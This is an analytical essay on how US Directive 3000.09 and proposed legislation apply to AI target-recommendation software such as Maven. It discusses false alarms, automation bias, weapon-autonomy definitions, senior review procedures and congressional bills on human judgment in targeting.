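Suppose that 10 of 1,000 target records are wrong and that reviewing a flagged record takes 30 minutes. Two invented versions of the software both find eight of the ten errors:

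| | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong records flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Correct records flagged | 50 | 396 |
| Time to review all flags | 29 hours | 202 hours |
| Wrong records without a flag | 2 | 2 |

A supplier could truthfully say that either version catches 80 percent of errors. But before a large attack, staff could probably review 58 flags but not 404.

The two wrong records without a flag are a danger in both versions. Reviewers who know that the software has checked a target may look at it less carefully. Testers would therefore have to compare complete teams with and without the new functions, under the same deadline, and count the wrong targets left on the approved list.

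They should also record what happens after each flag. If CNN's account is right, commanders had warnings about old intelligence before the war and went ahead anyway, so another warning on the screen might change nothing. Maven could instead block approval of a flagged target until a named person has examined a recent image. That would be harder to bypass. For a building, the check would take half an hour, which the attacker can almost always spare.

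## US Directive 3000.09 and recommending software

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), normally requires three senior Pentagon officials to approve a weapon that can choose its own targets before the US armed forces develop it, and three to approve it again before troops receive it. Software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, appears to need neither approval, even if its user accepts nearly all the recommendations.

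The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who directed the office responsible for the revision and co-wrote the aircraft study on automation bias, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision was "not a major policy change". He said the directive sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but does not prohibit any particular weapon.

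### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. In his order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. The order reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

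Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, or as a result of "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He therefore expected the update to cover recommending software as well as weapons. He had received no answer when he spoke to a reporter the following week, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

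No new version of Directive 3000.09 appears to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. There may be an unpublished one, since the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. On the public evidence, the January 2023 text is still in force. It may soon apply to many more weapons, because the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command that should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

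Trump's memorandum also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems generally, and standard methods for testing such AI. Both could cover Maven even if the new directive does not.

### Who selects the target

The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapon systems by whether the system or an operator selects the target. After activation, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Target selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

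A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as one particular formation of tanks, and not a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. An operator who directs a weapon to attack the three launchers on his screen has selected the targets, but if he sets it to attack any launchers it finds in the valley, the weapon selects them.

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, draw an operator's attention to them, prioritise those the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon at the end of its flight. The only condition is that the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets.

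The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend, so the same drone can meet both definitions. This happens, for example, when its software can choose targets but the crew's orders allow it to attack only targets the crew has chosen. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that could act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without the required approval, but that order does not remove the weapon's ability to choose targets.

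### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, since it permits weapons that, once activated, attack without further human input. A commander may exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where and when to activate the weapon and what it may attack.

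A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not contain the phrase "in the loop", which normally means that a person must start each action. NDTV reports that campaigners want a stricter standard of "meaningful human control".

A flexible standard is useful because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while staff planning to bomb a building may have weeks. A fixed minimum of one minute would endanger the ship and be far too short for the decision to bomb the building. But because the directive sets no minimum for any situation, it would be hard to prove that an officer who spent 20 seconds on a target had too little time to exercise appropriate judgment.

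The directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or to stop it or request new instructions. Screens must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

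### The senior review

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both the review before development and the one before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

Before development, the reviewers check whether the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target, and whether there is a credible test plan. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training and the legal review. They also verify that somebody will monitor changes in the environment, the data and the way people use the weapon. If the weapon's algorithms or intended targets later change substantially, it needs a new review.

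Four groups of weapons are exempt:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
2. autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they attack only equipment and an operator supervises them
3. supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only equipment
4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

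The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The exemptions for defensive weapons are easy to justify, because an incoming missile leaves little time and shooting it down seldom endangers civilians. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is much broader and assumes that the person who selects the target is the safeguard.

### Four ways to strike the lorry

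Suppose that a US headquarters again wants to strike the lorry carrying a missile launcher. The division of work between the software and the officer determines how the directive applies:

| Arrangement | Does the directive apply? | Deciding words | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software lists targets and a person chooses | Only if the software is part of a weapon system | "not weapon systems"; "cuing potential targets to operators" | No |
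| Software pairs the target with a weapon and a person clicks "approve" | Only if the software is part of a weapon system | "selected by an operator" | No |
| Software starts the attack and a person can stop it | Yes | "without further operator input after activation" | Yes, for this target |
| A drone follows a target that a person selected | Yes | "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets" | No |

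Maven might mark a lorry and 39 other objects as possible targets, from which an officer chooses the lorry. Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover Maven, which has no warhead. It also does not cover the surveillance drone that filmed the lorry if the drone is unarmed.

The Department of Defense leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate military dictionary. A lawyer could argue that a platform that sends the strike order to a missile battery belongs to the same weapon system as the missile. If so, Maven would have to meet the directive's standards for testing, training and screen design. It would still not need senior review, because showing potential targets to an operator is one of the functions permitted in a semi-autonomous weapon.

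Suppose the software proposes striking a lorry with a particular missile, and an officer clicks "approve". The better reading of the directive is that the click turns the lorry from a potential target into a selected one, because the directive allows software to identify potential targets. A strict reader might object that the software identified the lorry for engagement and the officer merely accepted its choice.

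The officer does not have to look at a minimum amount of evidence or compare alternatives. Legally, he selects the lorry whether he clicks after two seconds or after an hour. He could probably also approve 50 individually identified targets with a single click. The software's choice of missile does not affect the classification, because the definitions concern only the target. The classification would be the same even if the software recommended a bomb large enough to kill a family next to the lorry.

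If the software selects the lorry and launches the missile unless someone intervenes, it is part of what the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Soldiers often say the supervisor is "on the loop". The lorry is not attacking a base or a ship, so the exemptions for defence do not apply and the system needs both reviews.

The outcome would be different if the software started only a preliminary step, such as sending a drone for a closer look or passing an order to a crew that still decided whether to fire. A person would still start the attack.

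Under Directive 3000.09, the supervisor of an autonomous weapon must be able to stop it before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". This implies a minimum time to intervene. The directive has no similar requirement for the officer who approves targets. Suppose a missile flies for five minutes and the supervisor can divert it until the last 20 seconds. He has 280 seconds to watch one missile, but only 28 seconds for each if ten are in the air. An officer who approves a target every 45 seconds has less time for each than the supervisor of one missile, but more than the supervisor of ten.

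The directive therefore distinguishes systems by what happens if the person does nothing, not by how much time people have to think. If the officer who must approve a strike is distracted, the lorry drives away, whereas a strike that goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it will hit the lorry. This difference is a good reason to review the supervised system more strictly, but a weak reason not to review the other at all.

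If a crew selects the lorry on video and the drone then steers itself to it, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. Losing the lorry behind some trees and locking on to a tractor by mistake would be a failure, but would not change that classification. If the drone's designers intended it to look for another launcher after losing the first, it is autonomous and needs the reviews. If the pilot flies it by hand all the way, as experienced Ukrainian pilots often prefer, the directive probably does not apply, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually.

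### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which replaces the 2018 manual that sets out the six steps of the kill chain. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg reviewed the changes in an article carried by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop" and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". According to the chapter, AI will shorten the time from sensor to shooter and raise the tempo of operations.

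The new doctrine also expands the guidance on reducing civilian harm. It warns against over-reliance on AI, and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine acknowledges that AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but supplies none.

The published quotations do not make clear whether "actions" means attacks, or searching for targets and drafting plans. If it means attacks, the chapter describes the arrangement in which a person can only stop the software, and most such systems would need senior review under the 2023 directive. If it means searching or drafting, software can already start those actions without any review. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but this describes present systems and does not rule out a plan to change them.

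The warning about over-reliance is harder to follow at the pace predicted in the same chapter. A commander told to go faster and check more carefully needs either extra staff or a rule about which check comes first. Hegseth has cut the staff who specialise in civilian harm, and the reported passages contain no such rule.

### The missile and the list

Directive 3000.09 may require two senior reviews for a drone that can find and attack a single tank on its own. It requires none for a platform that proposes 1,000 targets a day for people to approve, although the platform affects far more attacks. The people who build and configure the platform shape each choice before the approving officer sees it, including which targets he can choose from.

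The directive is designed to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. This definition fits a missile that goes astray better than an error in a target list. In Minab, according to officials involved in the investigation, staff meant to hit the building but believed it was a naval facility. The children were not the intended targets, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the strike was an unintended engagement. A test of the missile alone would have found no fault, because it hit the building it was aimed at.

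Defenders of the current arrangement answer that other rules already cover recommending software. The law of war imposes the same duty to verify a target whether an analyst or a computer suggested it. Targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever automated tools they use. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The Pentagon also has ethical principles for AI and rules for testing it.

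This argument is persuasive about who is responsible. No commander should be able to blame a ranking algorithm, and adding a review by three officials in Washington could make responsibility less clear. But those rules mostly apply when a commander attacks or after something has gone wrong. The senior review happens before anyone uses the weapon, when developers can still change it. A commander in a hurry also cannot check how often the software mistakes a crane for a launcher.

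The testing rules are the part of the defence that outsiders can check best. In October 2026 the GAO reported on ten of the more than 300 projects in which the Pentagon is using AI, including systems that identify targets and tools for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results of a survey of one official for each project:

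| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The first answer is not necessarily bad, because a team that has looked for risks should find some. Ten projects are also a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But the tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, said a memo does not have the force of a department instruction. People developing AI tools can therefore fail to follow some of the existing rules without breaking a binding requirement. The division that helps teams apply the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February.

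If all AI software went through the senior review, two half-day reviews for each of 300 projects would take the officials 300 working days. Maven's developers have changed its software in 90-day cycles. A more practical rule would cover only software that nominates targets or weapons and let a less senior board examine routine changes. The board could ask the same questions about training, monitoring and changes in the data. Such a board might have discovered before the war that some of Maven's users expected the software to flag outdated intelligence.

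### Changing the definition

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the software that directs many drones increasingly makes the important decisions. They want the definition to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one.

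That would settle whether Maven could count as an autonomous weapon system if it launched attacks itself. It would not cover Maven as the Pentagon describes it today, because a person still approves each target. Bondar and Mande also write that their change would cover any agent in the armed forces "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That wording is much broader and could include a program that only ranks targets. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two versions, because only the broader one covers software that recommends targets.

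Unlike most critics, they want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from its use in Ukraine. They see a better definition as part of adopting the technology faster. A wider definition could slow adoption if it comes without a workable review, but a quick review that people treat as a formality would add little protection.

The international debate also largely focuses on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants a ban, NDTV reports. A growing number of states and private organisations also want a ban or regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The mandate for the UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers only lethal autonomous weapon systems, so software that leaves approval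 to a person is at most a side issue there.

In 2021 the ICRC proposed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, so the proposal does not cover recommending software either. In its 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, the ICRC discusses decision support and calls for human control and judgment over decisions with serious consequences for people. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked states for their views on military AI outside autonomous weapons, which could include targeting platforms, but the request sets no binding rules.

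### Two bills in Congress

The most concrete proposals are in the two chambers' drafts of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate version would impose the stricter duties. It would write the directive's review process into law and require that people be able to supervise and stop the systems the directive covers (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses. In a separate section, senators ask for a study of whether AI weakens essential military skills. That study could show whether targeteers can still find launchers in unmarked images.

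It is unclear whether these duties would apply to recommending software. NOTUS reports that the Senate bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a narrower ban on using AI to apply lethal force without such judgment. Maven helps plan attacks, but a person applies the force, so the narrower ban might not cover it. Even under the wider ban, an officer's quick click might be enough, because the bill does not define the level of judgment required.

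Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would write the directive into law. Small Wars Journal's claim that it would block the removal of people from the kill chain seems too optimistic if the amendment only copies the directive, which allows autonomous weapons after review. Putting the directive's definitions into law would also make it harder for the Pentagon to extend them later to software that makes recommendations.

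The House version comes closest to closing the gap. An amendment would require the Pentagon to update its policy on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The amendment names target development, recommendations to attack, and weaponeering, which means choosing a weapon and how to use it. Maven clearly does this kind of work. But Liang finds the House bill less specific than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon, which could respond with a policy that requires very little.

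Congress could combine the House's scope with the Senate's record-keeping requirement. If the records included what the officer opened and how long he spent on each target, investigators could tell whether he had properly reviewed a target or just quickly clicked to approve it. The records would also give commanders a reason to notice when one person was approving 80 targets an hour.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update to the directive because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But he thinks Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans make the decision to use force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months.

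Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and negotiators were working on a joint version later that month, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, so the current Republican majority has little time to finish the bill. If the negotiators drop the House amendment, the Pentagon can still extend its review to recommending software by changing the directive.
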